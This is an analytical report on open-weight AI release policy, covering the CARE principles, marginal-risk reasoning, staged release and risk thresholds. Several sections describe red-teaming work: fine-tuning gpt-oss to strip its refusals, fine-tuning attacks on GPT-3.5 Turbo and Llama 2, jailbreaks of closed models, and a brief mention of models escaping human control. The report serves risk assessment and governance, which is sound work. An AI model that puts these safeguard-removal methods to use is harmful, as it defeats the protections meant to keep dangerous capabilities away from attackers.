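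Smith and colleagues note that these aims are compatible but compete for resources. People therefore have to decide what the next grant should pay for. Most models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, so a general shortage of published models does not seem to be the main obstacle, though someone whose language no model handles well could fairly disagree. Several participants favoured small, purpose-built systems, which partly avoid the choice because they can be both new and cheap to run.

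However, meaningful access is a poor test of whether a single developer has acted responsibly. If a release were responsible only when people everywhere could use it, three university researchers could never publish responsibly, while a company with money for training courses could. Providing meaningful access makes more sense as a duty of governments and funders. It can also be a fair test of a company's claims. A company that says it is democratising AI should be able to say who can run its model and on what hardware.

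### Compulsory or conditional?

One group's proposals included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities."

The argument for making openness mandatory is that companies with a choice can publish the parts of their AI systems that attract customers and withhold those that a critic or competitor would need. If openness is supposed to take power away from dominant companies, the law may have to require it. Some proposals would have forced companies to open their models, or at least to make them available for research and accountability. The obvious objection is that such a law would also force companies to release dangerous models and private data.

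The group's two statements contradict each other only if "compulsory" means "without exception". Taxes, for example, are compulsory but have exemptions. The workshop also proposed this kind of arrangement for public procurement, with openness as the norm for publicly funded systems and narrow exceptions where it could endanger vulnerable groups.

The remaining disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Under the procurement proposal, whoever wants to keep a model private would presumably have to show that publishing it could do harm. Özcan and colleagues would require whoever wants to publish it to show that it is safe. If people understand a model's risks well, both rules should lead to the same decision. If there is little evidence, as is often the case for a new model, the model would be published under the procurement rule but not under Özcan and colleagues' rule.

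Nobody can undo a release, whereas an agency can publish next year what it withholds today, and this favours caution. But delay also does harm, for example by holding up research, and a requirement to prove safety becomes a permanent ban if nobody pays for the tests.

People's views on compelling openness do not follow from whether they see it as an end or a means, although Smith and colleagues tend to group these questions together. Someone can value openness for its own sake and still accept limits on it, while someone who values it only as a check on corporate power may want the law to compel it for that reason.

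### Is openness enough by itself?

Some contributions treated openness as the main way to achieve inclusion and collective control. The reasoning is presumably that if anyone may copy and change a model, its maker cannot impose a bad decision for long, because dissatisfied users can start their own version. Experience offers some support for this. According to Stanford CRFM, Chowdhury, who organised a public contest to find faults in AI models, thought the open source community had often done a good job of "public enforcement" against risky practices.

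Other participants thought that the value of openness depended on who builds, governs and uses a system. The history of software supports this view. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, quotes an account of how large technology companies first fought open source and later embraced it because it let them set standards and benefit from other people's free labour. The agency thought that something similar might happen in AI, and that the same history showed how open weights could lower costs and increase competition.

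A case that Smith and colleagues mention can support either side. Users found that DeepSeek's model would not discuss the events in Tiananmen Square. Because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, other developers can retrain it to answer. But people who use the original model still get the refusal, and somebody has to have the money and motive to make a better version, and users have to hear about it.

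### A small community's recordings

The four disagreements are easier to judge in a particular case. Suppose a university wants to publish several hundred hours of recordings in an Indigenous language with few speakers, along with a speech-recognition model it trained on the recordings.

The CARE principles address the use of such data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019. According to the summary in Sunawi's *CARE Principles*, an online explainer, the letters stand for:

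- collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them
- authority to control: they have the right to govern how others collect, access and use their data, including their languages
- responsibility: people who work with the data must build respectful relationships and support Indigenous self-determination
- ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

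CARE complements FAIR, an earlier set of principles under which open scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR covers the properties of a dataset, and CARE adds concern for the people the data describes and the purposes for which others use it. LINCS, a Canadian research project, argues in *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* that FAIR and similar principles ignore history and differences in power.

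The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls CARE a minimum standard and gives priority to a community's own rules where they exist. It also applies the principles to existing data, so they would cover the university's old recordings. The university would have to ask the community and accept a refusal. *IKTRACE* (2026) recounts how Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster whose licence came up in the dispute over training data, refused companies' offers to buy its recordings. The broadcaster named its licence after kaitiakitanga, the Māori concept of guardianship.

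Anyone who values openness as an end has to say whose freedom matters here, because letting strangers use the recordings for any purpose takes away the speakers' freedom to refuse. It seems more useful to ask whether publication would help keep the language alive. Volunteers might use the recordings to build dictionaries and keyboards, but a company might also use them to build products it then sells back to the speakers. A working phone app would probably help the speakers more than a page of downloads, which is a reason to favour meaningful access over further releases. The case looks like a justified exception to compulsory openness, and CARE makes clear who should decide.

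CARE does not resolve every disagreement within a community. The elders who made the recordings may want something different from the grandchildren who would use the app. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance defers to local rules on such matters, but some communities don't have any yet.

Like the hospital with its patient records, the university could keep the recordings private and still release an open source model. Anyone could then use the model for any purpose, including to transcribe the speakers' intercepted phone calls. Some workshop participants wanted people to be able to withdraw models, but if the community objected after release, the university could delete only its own copy. The community's authority is therefore most useful before release, and it should cover the weights as well as the recordings.

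### A public model that its agency wants to withhold

Suppose a national research agency spends public money on a model that turns out to be very good at finding software flaws. The agency refuses to publish it, saying that criminals would use it.

Taxpayers have a claim on a model they fund, but that does not obviously entitle them to a copy. They also fund weapons research and the upkeep of other people's medical records without gaining a right to copies of either. They do seem entitled to some benefit from the model and to an explanation if they are refused a copy.

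The workshop's procurement proposal fits the case badly because its exception covers openness that could endanger vulnerable groups, while an attack on banks or power stations endangers everyone. Widening the exception to any serious danger would cover the model, but it would also make it easy for an agency to cite safety to hide other reasons for keeping the model closed. For example, the model might perform worse than promised, the agency might have trained it on material it had no right to use, or ministers might hope to sell it.

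Özcan and colleagues would support the refusal if nobody had shown that the model was safe to publish. But they want developers to base release decisions on concrete, testable criteria, so the agency would have to name the test it used, give the result and say what result would change its decision. Meanwhile, it could let approved researchers use the model.

The agency could not use the community's argument. CARE gives people authority to control the data that describes them, which protects them from more powerful institutions. Here the agency is the more powerful institution and holds the model, and the public has little means of challenging it. An agency that withholds something the public paid for should have to give evidence of harm, whereas a community can refuse to hand over its own voices without proving that anyone would misuse them. Both are forms of conditional openness, and both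 the agency and the community would say they were acting responsibly.

### When any degree of openness can count as responsible

Smith and colleagues recognise a danger in their own conclusion that there is no single right degree of openness. Because legitimate values support many positions between fully open and fully closed, a company can choose the position that suits its business and then cite whichever value matches it. A company that publishes nothing can appeal to safety, and one that publishes the weights but not the data can appeal to both access and privacy. Smith and colleagues think this flexibility strengthens companies' power to define responsible openness for themselves.

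Özcan and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek then published an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, but these do not measure that risk. Anthropic could call its policy cautious and DeepSeek could call its own generous, though each description also suited the company's business.

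The Chinese companies' commitment has the same weakness. Concordia AI found the details of its implementation unclear, and a promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to break until someone defines "appropriate".

Smith and colleagues respond that people should state the competing values openly and find ways to govern the choice between them. That would help, but a company can state any value it likes. A developer who calls a decision responsible should also say in advance what would show that it was not. Claims of openness are easier to test. White and colleagues argue that such claims are hard to verify without a standard framework, and their list of components provides one. For "responsible", the developer would have to give a reason and a test for each decision to publish or withhold something. The table gives examples.

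| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| "We are withholding the data to protect patients." | The data contains no patient records, or the developer could easily have removed them. |
| "This model is safe to publish." | Outside testers fine-tune it, and it exceeds the danger level that the developer named beforehand. |
| "This model is too dangerous to publish." | It adds nothing to what published models can do, or the developer sells the same ability without checks. |
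| "We are publishing it so that public services can use it." | Two years later, hardly any do. |
| "The community agreed." | Nobody asked the body that governs the community's data. |

Such tests would not end the disagreement about values. Two developers could set very different danger levels and each pass its own test, so someone else has to set the level or at least be able to challenge it. Outsiders also need to see the results. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the model against the company's own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

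Testing also costs money, so requiring it would revive the complaint about burdens on open developers. If the requirements grew with a model's abilities, as in the Partnership on AI's guidance, the makers of most small models would have little to do. Timing is a harder problem for the most capable models. A developer that withholds data for a bad reason can publish it later, but one that wrongly claims a model is safe has to discover the error before publication, when the outsiders who might find it usually don't have the weights.

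## Marginal risk: comparing a release with what already exists

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm if the developer publishes it minus the expected harm if the developer does not. Absolute risk is the total expected harm, whatever its source. A developer who tests a model before release needs a baseline for the results, because dangerous information in a new model is less worrying if any library already has it than if nobody could find it before.

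*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for assessing how people might misuse open-weight models. The following year, the first edition of the government-backed *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness relative to existing alternatives.

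Assessors should report the increase in harm expected from a release as a number as well as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

### Six steps and two examples

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six steps from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. The table summarises the two cases they worked through, as of February 2024.

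| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat, the attackers and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know, or public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools, some of them free | Photo editors and older face-swapping tools already caused serious harm |
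| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws; defenders can search first | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many documented cases; open models made the abuse much easier for non-experts |
| 5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the models too | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
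| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Released models stay in use even if later ones have strong safeguards |

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low in the first case and considerable in the second. The method therefore does not automatically favour openness, although its critics sometimes treat it as an excuse for publishing. It also makes the source of a disagreement easier to find. Two people who both call open models a "cyber risk" may have different attackers in mind, or one may be counting defences that the other leaves out.

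### The evidence in 2024 and since

Kapoor and colleagues also chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which steps it had completed. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material had completed them all. The study of biological weapons did not compare a model's help with what was already on the internet. Seger and colleagues, who favour alternatives to publishing the most capable models, discussed cyberattacks without clearly identifying the attackers or giving evidence that open models had contributed to real incidents. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that none of the other six studies was enough to show an added risk to society, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

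That review is now out of date. When it was written, the open models were ones like Llama 2, and two experiments had found that language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over an internet search in gathering information for a biological attack. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. It also found that models could manage only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, but in 2025 began to complete ones that typically require ten years' experience. Security analyses by AI companies showed that criminals and state-linked groups were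 using AI in real attacks.

The low rating for software flaws therefore needs to be reassessed. Kapoor and colleagues anticipated this in their sixth step, where they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. But most of the new evidence comes from closed models, so it is relevant to an open release only if open models are not far behind.

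### If the same help is available elsewhere

The usual argument for publishing a capable model has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Another model or tool already gives the same harmful help.
2. The people who would misuse the new model know about the existing one and can easily use it.
3. Having both gives them no more than having either.
4. The harm does not grow with the number of models or users.
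5. Publishing the new model therefore adds little risk.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined a similar argument in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London non-profit. Some companies say they may relax their safeguards if a competitor offers a similar model with weaker ones. Many of the flaws in that reasoning also apply to the argument for publishing a model.

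The first premise is easiest to test when the existing model is open, because the developer can download it and run the same tests on both models. If the existing model is closed, the developer may have to rely on a rival's published scores, which may come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. A closed model with good safeguards also does not give the same help, however high it scores.

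People who want to do harm may also not know which model would help them most. A release by a famous company could alert people to an ability when they had never heard of the alternative. Williams and colleagues think that switching between models is usually but not always easy, since some need more computing power or technical skill than others. These obstacles weaken the second premise more for amateurs than for a well-funded state.

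The third premise looks the weakest. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may find weaknesses in closed models by studying a similar open one. A release could therefore raise the risk from other companies' models.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the harm. Someone planning an attack may need only one capable model, but dangerous health advice does more damage as more people receive it. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be nearly 2%.

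The argument therefore works in a fairly narrow case, where the existing model is open, well known and as easy to use as the new one, and the main worry is skilled attackers who would find the existing model anyway. It is weak when the developer compares an open release with a closed model, or when the harm comes from ordinary users.

Asking only what one model changes can also overlook risks that more than one model could cause. Under Meta's 2025 safety framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two models were each sufficient for the catastrophe, neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who falls ill after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill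 without exposure at their mine, yet some courts would hold every owner liable.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the objection more bluntly. It calls the idea an excuse to keep building dangerous systems and asks readers to imagine a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other careless laboratories would hardly make this one acceptable. Williams and colleagues note that biologists do sometimes reason in terms of marginal risk, since one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories work under strict outside oversight, and AI companies mostly do not.

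### When the baseline is an earlier release

The baseline can be the world before modern AI or the world with every model now available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper from 2025, found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which they used. The choice matters because, under the second baseline, each release becomes part of what later releases are compared with.

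A rule that lets each release raise the risk of some attack by 5% over the existing level can permit a large total increase. If ten developers each released a model that raised the risk by 5%, all ten would comply, but the risk would end up about 63% higher than where it started (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns that shifting baselines can hide a rise in absolute risk.

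The tenth developer could reasonably reply that the risk is already 55% above its starting point, and that refusing to publish would prevent only the last 8 percentage points, because the other nine models are on people's computers and will stay there. The 8-point increase is the relevant figure for that developer's decision, while a government deciding whether to limit releases needs the cumulative increase. Developers should therefore report both, measuring the cumulative increase from a baseline fixed at a stated date.

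*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a way to produce the fixed figure. The method first estimates how likely each stage of an attack is without language models, using historical rates, past incidents and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. This keeps the baseline fixed, but there is little history to work from for attacks that have rarely or never happened.

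A moving baseline also gives the least careful developer too much influence. If one company publishes a dangerous model, its rivals can say their own releases add little risk. In October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models in this way, according to Williams and colleagues. In its framework, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by promising to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The problem gets worse if developers also count models they only expect rivals to release, because each could then justify a reckless release by predicting that a rival will make one.

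### Monitoring and the gains for defenders

Opponents of a release point out that a closed model, which its developer can monitor and correct, may carry less risk than an open one with equal abilities. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Users can get around many of their safeguards, and a monitoring system cannot easily tell whether someone looking for flaws in a program owns it or plans to attack it. Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high, though falling, rate. A comparison of an open model with a closed one should include an estimate of how much monitoring reduces the closed model's risk.

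The strongest reply from supporters of openness is that releases can also help defenders. If, in the example of ten releases, defenders improved enough after each one to cut the new level of risk by 5%, the total would end slightly below where it began. AI agents have already helped defenders by finding previously unknown flaws in software, which the owners can then repair, and Google reported in 2025 that its Big Sleep agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open models let defenders run and adapt such tools on their own computers, without depending on a few closed providers.

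However, marginal reasoning should apply to benefits too. If defenders could do the same work with a closed model, the open release adds only independence, privacy and perhaps a lower price. These matter to a small hospital that cannot send its code to an outside company, but they are only part of AI's value for defence. The balance also varies between fields. People can often fix a software flaw within days, while developing a vaccine takes much longer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

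Defences can be independent of the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that social media platforms can moderate content, security companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients for weapons. This is a better reason to fund such measures than to publish a dangerous model before they are in place, especially as Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related threats.

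### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Developers used to estimate the danger of an open-weight model mainly by checking how often it refused harmful requests. This tests only the published version, which users can modify. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave the same warning about its tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards.

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe an imagined attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who can fine-tune a model but cannot build one as good from scratch. Acting as this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's training methods to remove the model's refusals and then improve its performance in biology and cybersecurity. They compared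 the results with three open-weight models (from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

Removing the refusals worked almost completely and did not noticeably reduce the model's general abilities. The other results were more reassuring:

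- In biology, the altered model beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
- On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the dangers of biotechnology, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web access.
- In cybersecurity, extra training helped little, and no version did better than o3. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints.

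OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but did not significantly advance them, and it released the model partly for this reason.

The test was a clear improvement on counting refusals, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. For the biology tests, however, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by defeating its safeguards. That sets the closed baseline at its highest and makes gpt-oss look less dangerous. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their training data was limited, that better tools might have drawn out more ability, and that most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

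OpenAI chose both the tests and the level that counted as dangerous. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the approach measures risk against a baseline that keeps changing and lacks external oversight. It also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a high level of danger even if no single release raised the risk much, and that developers should also consider absolute risk. The finding about gpt-oss should not reassure anyone about a model published in late 2026, when both open and closed models are far more capable.

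### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI, a government tester, has since measured the gap between open and closed models more directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

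The lower figure comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the closed Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because there were fewer simulations than separate tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there would not guarantee success against a well-defended company.

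The models differed more in price than in ability. A full attempt at one of these simulations cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. If two models are equally able, the cheaper one helps an attacker more because the attacker can afford more attempts, so a marginal-risk estimate that uses only test scores may be too low.

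Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's next model was still well below the best closed models. It did beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These results cover only cyber ability. Raschka's estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in December 2026 is about general performance and doesn't measure danger.

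Supporters of a release can argue that an open model adds no new ability to the world because closed models had it months before, while opponents can reply that the release makes the ability available permanently and without monitoring. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. On this view, a release is less risky if defenders have used the time well. Four months may be enough for a bank to update its software, but probably not for a hospital whose equipment depends on a supplier that has gone out of business.

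A gap in months also does not show how large the next step will be. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

### What the comparison can decide

Most leading releases fall between two clear cases. In the first, an existing open model does better than the new one on every relevant test after both get the same harmful fine-tuning, and it is as cheap and easy to use. The new release then probably adds little misuse risk. In the second, the new model can do something dangerous that no other available model can, even after determined attempts to defeat the closed models' safeguards. The claim that people could get the same help elsewhere is then false.

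There is no accepted way to turn test scores into an estimate of harm. gpt-oss beat DeepSeek's model by three to five points, but nobody knows how many additional attacks would follow from that difference. The answer depends on whether a lack of information was stopping attackers, or a lack of materials, laboratory skills or motive.

Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete rule for release. It does not weigh risks against benefits, count what people lose when a developer withholds a model, or cover unforeseen dangers. Bengio and colleagues consider marginal risk useful but hard to apply, because it depends on how people will use a model after release, and they warn that small increases can add up. They say developers should not publish open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including what happens when someone removes the safeguards. For models too weak to be dangerous,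 they think the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

That tolerance is a matter of judgement, and so is the choice of who decides. A developer can measure the risk its own release adds, but it has little reason to track the risk added by everyone else's. A government, or a group of developers acting together, is a more natural choice to set a limit on the total.

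## Conditions on release: stages, restricted access and risk thresholds

A developer who decides that publishing a model would add too much risk can still let people use it through a website, give approved researchers deeper access, or delay publication until defenders have had time to prepare. These options matter most for very capable models, where a reckless release or a needless refusal would do the most harm. Someone also has to decide who gets access and when the restrictions end.

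### The gradient of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options into six levels, using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists.
2. Gradual or staged release: the developer opens the system in steps and studies the risks in between.
3. Hosted access: people use the system on the developer's servers, usually by typing requests and reading answers.
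4. Cloud or API access: outsiders' programs can query the system and sometimes fine-tune it.
5. Downloadable: people can get the weights but not every other component, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: people can get everything.

Audits and outside research become easier further down the list, but misuse becomes harder to control. The second level fits awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the others describe what people can do at one moment. Solaiman treats gating, which means admitting only selected people, as a separate choice, so a developer can gate a hosted model or a download, or open either to everyone.

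The table compares the main arrangements. Staged release has no row of its own because it moves a model from one row to another.

| Arrangement | Benefits of openness it keeps | What users lose | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use by anyone | Wide use without special hardware; outsiders can test the answers | Privacy, a permanent copy, a view of the internals | Monitor, filter, repair or withdraw the model |
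| Structured access for approved people | Independent testing and, if the terms allow it, fine-tuning and study of the internals | Freedom from the developer's permission | All of the above, and choose the users |
| Gated download | Private use, fine-tuning and study of the internals, for approved people | Access for everyone else | Screen applicants, but not monitor use or recall copies |
| Public download | The same, for anyone with the hardware | Training data and code, unless the developer publishes them | Publish a better version and hope people switch |

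How much a restriction hinders research depends on the kind of research. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, found that most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights, while researchers who used closed models almost exclusively sent prompts and studied the output. Hosted access therefore barely limits someone checking a model's answers for bias, but it prevents nearly all work on tracing which part of the network causes that bias.

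Gated download is the least stable of the four. Solaiman points out that researchers share things within their circles, and that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass on the weights. If 1,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking their copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Solaiman also says that gating a download still hinders casual misuse. It is better suited to a model whose release would be regrettable but not catastrophic.

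### Release is not the same as access

The gradient describes what a developer makes available, which may differ from what people can use. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) named three things that turn availability into practical access: resources, such as hardware and the price of each query; technical usability, since many people need a hosted service or a simple interface; and utility, including whether the model works in the user's language.

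By this measure, a closed chatbot can be more accessible than an open-weight model that needs a rack of specialised chips. Closed models are also not necessarily safe. Solaiman gives the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025, who had used ChatGPT. A release decision should therefore cover price and convenience as well as the weights. A developer who publishes a huge model and also offers it cheaply through an unfiltered service has made two release decisions, and the second may give more people access.

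### What the stages are for

In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and used the intervals to study misuse with outside partners. It could not reverse any of these releases, but the earlier models were weaker. Most of the recent proposals instead keep the model the same and widen the group that can use it. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it first offered as a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

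The most detailed recent plan is Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Mira Murati's AI company published in July 2026. It asks whether the model is safe and whether the surroundings are ready for it, and gives each stage a job:

- Defenders get early hosted access, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model to build better defences, such as programs that find software flaws.
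- Vetted safety researchers can examine the internals, because much of what people know about weak safeguards came from studying open weights.
- The public gets monitored access, so that the company can see patterns of misuse before the controls come off.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines says this offers most of the benefits of openness while allowing the provider to monitor use and revoke access. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such a service, Tinker, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes customisation as the company's current focus.

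*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that this middle stage has the same weakness that restrictions on weights are meant to fix. Researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as well as from the open-weight Llama 2, so restricting downloads would leave part of the problem in place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) replies that a provider can detect such an attack and cut off the attacker, while nobody can do either once the weights are public. This seems right, but it assumes that the provider monitors fine-tuning and recognises attacks. A service that lets any paying customer fine-tune a model and never checks the result offers little of this protection.

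Staged release also reveals less about some dangers than others. A serious attacker may avoid a service that keeps records and wait until the model can be downloaded, so little observed misuse during monitored use is weak evidence that a public release would be safe. Helping defenders is a stronger reason for early access, because the flaws they repair stay repaired whatever attackers do.

It is also hard to decide when a model should move to the next stage of release. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify that move, how to measure readiness or what should halt progress. Without such criteria, a staged release is hard to distinguish from a delay with a fixed end date, or from a permanently closed model whose owner promises to open it one day.

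### Four dimensions and a lower threshold

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai published in November 2026, attempts to supply a decision rule. It applies only to models near the frontier in dangerous fields, so it exempts the makers of small models. Tse and colleagues ask assessors to consider four dimensions together.

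Deployment environment (E) covers where people will run the model and under what oversight. The developer of a closed model can set the terms of use in its own service, but an open-weight model can end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project with no oversight.

Threat source (T) covers who or what could cause harm, including accidents. For misuse, the framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and well-resourced actors who can match the model developer's own staff. These groups help each other. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, and an ordinary user then only needs to know how to download it.

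Enabling capability (C) is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. Assessors have to measure what a well-resourced actor could make the model do by fine-tuning its weights, even if the published version refuses to do it. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues, are an example.

Societal resilience (R) is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It includes computer security, public awareness of manipulation, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. Open models can improve resilience by giving defenders better tools, but this lowers overall risk only if the defences spread faster than the attacks.

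A model crosses the threshold when "E, T, and C together outpace what R can absorb". Tse and colleagues describe this as a holistic judgement and attach no units to any of the four. They do say that the threshold should be set at a lower level of ability for an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can tolerate more ability because filters, account checks and monitoring can stop people from using a dangerous ability to do harm. If those controls stopped nine attempts in ten (an invented figure), publishing the same model would let ten times as many through.

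If assessors have already tested the model with its refusals removed, lowering the threshold because people can remove them would count the same danger twice. The lack of monitoring and the larger number of possible attackers still justify lowering it somewhat.

The resulting judgement puts the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if others remove the safeguards. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of problems.
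- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms. The developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, for example by hosting it while deciding about the weights.
- Red: the risk is unacceptable. The developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer cannot undo the release, so other people have to strengthen their defences instead. The framework's example of choosing a release channel is Z.ai's own staged release of GLM-5.3.

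The framework takes its red and yellow lines from an earlier document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines mark early warnings. The framework adds no numerical cut-offs, even though its main argument is that cut-offs for open weights should be lower. The borrowed lines also cover loss of human control over AI, but Tse and colleagues leave that danger out of their own list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

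### An invented model in the yellow zone

Suppose a company wants to publish Alder, a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights. Alder refuses nearly all requests to attack computers, but after the company's testers remove the refusals, it breaks into 6 of 10 simulated hospital networks. The best existing open-weight model breaks into 3 after the same treatment, and a closed rival is thought to manage 7.

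The deployment environment is permissive. Few people own a computer that could run Alder, but anyone can rent one, and some hosting company would probably offer the model without filters within days. The cost of fine-tuning such a large model would deter an amateur, so the most likely threat source is a professional team. But that team could publish its altered version, so the company has to count amateurs as a threat too. The relevant score for enabling capability is 6 out of 10, no matter how reliably the original model refuses harmful requests. The targets' resilience is poor because many hospitals depend on old equipment and take months to fix a known flaw.

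The company then compares the result with its risk thresholds. In this example, the yellow threshold is breaking into several undefended networks, and the red threshold is breaking into well-defended ones without human help. Alder crosses the yellow threshold but not the red one, so it goes in the yellow zone. The company keeps the weights private, offers the hosted model to hospital security teams, and later lets vetted teams fine-tune it. A closed developer with good monitoring might have sold the same model to the public straight away.

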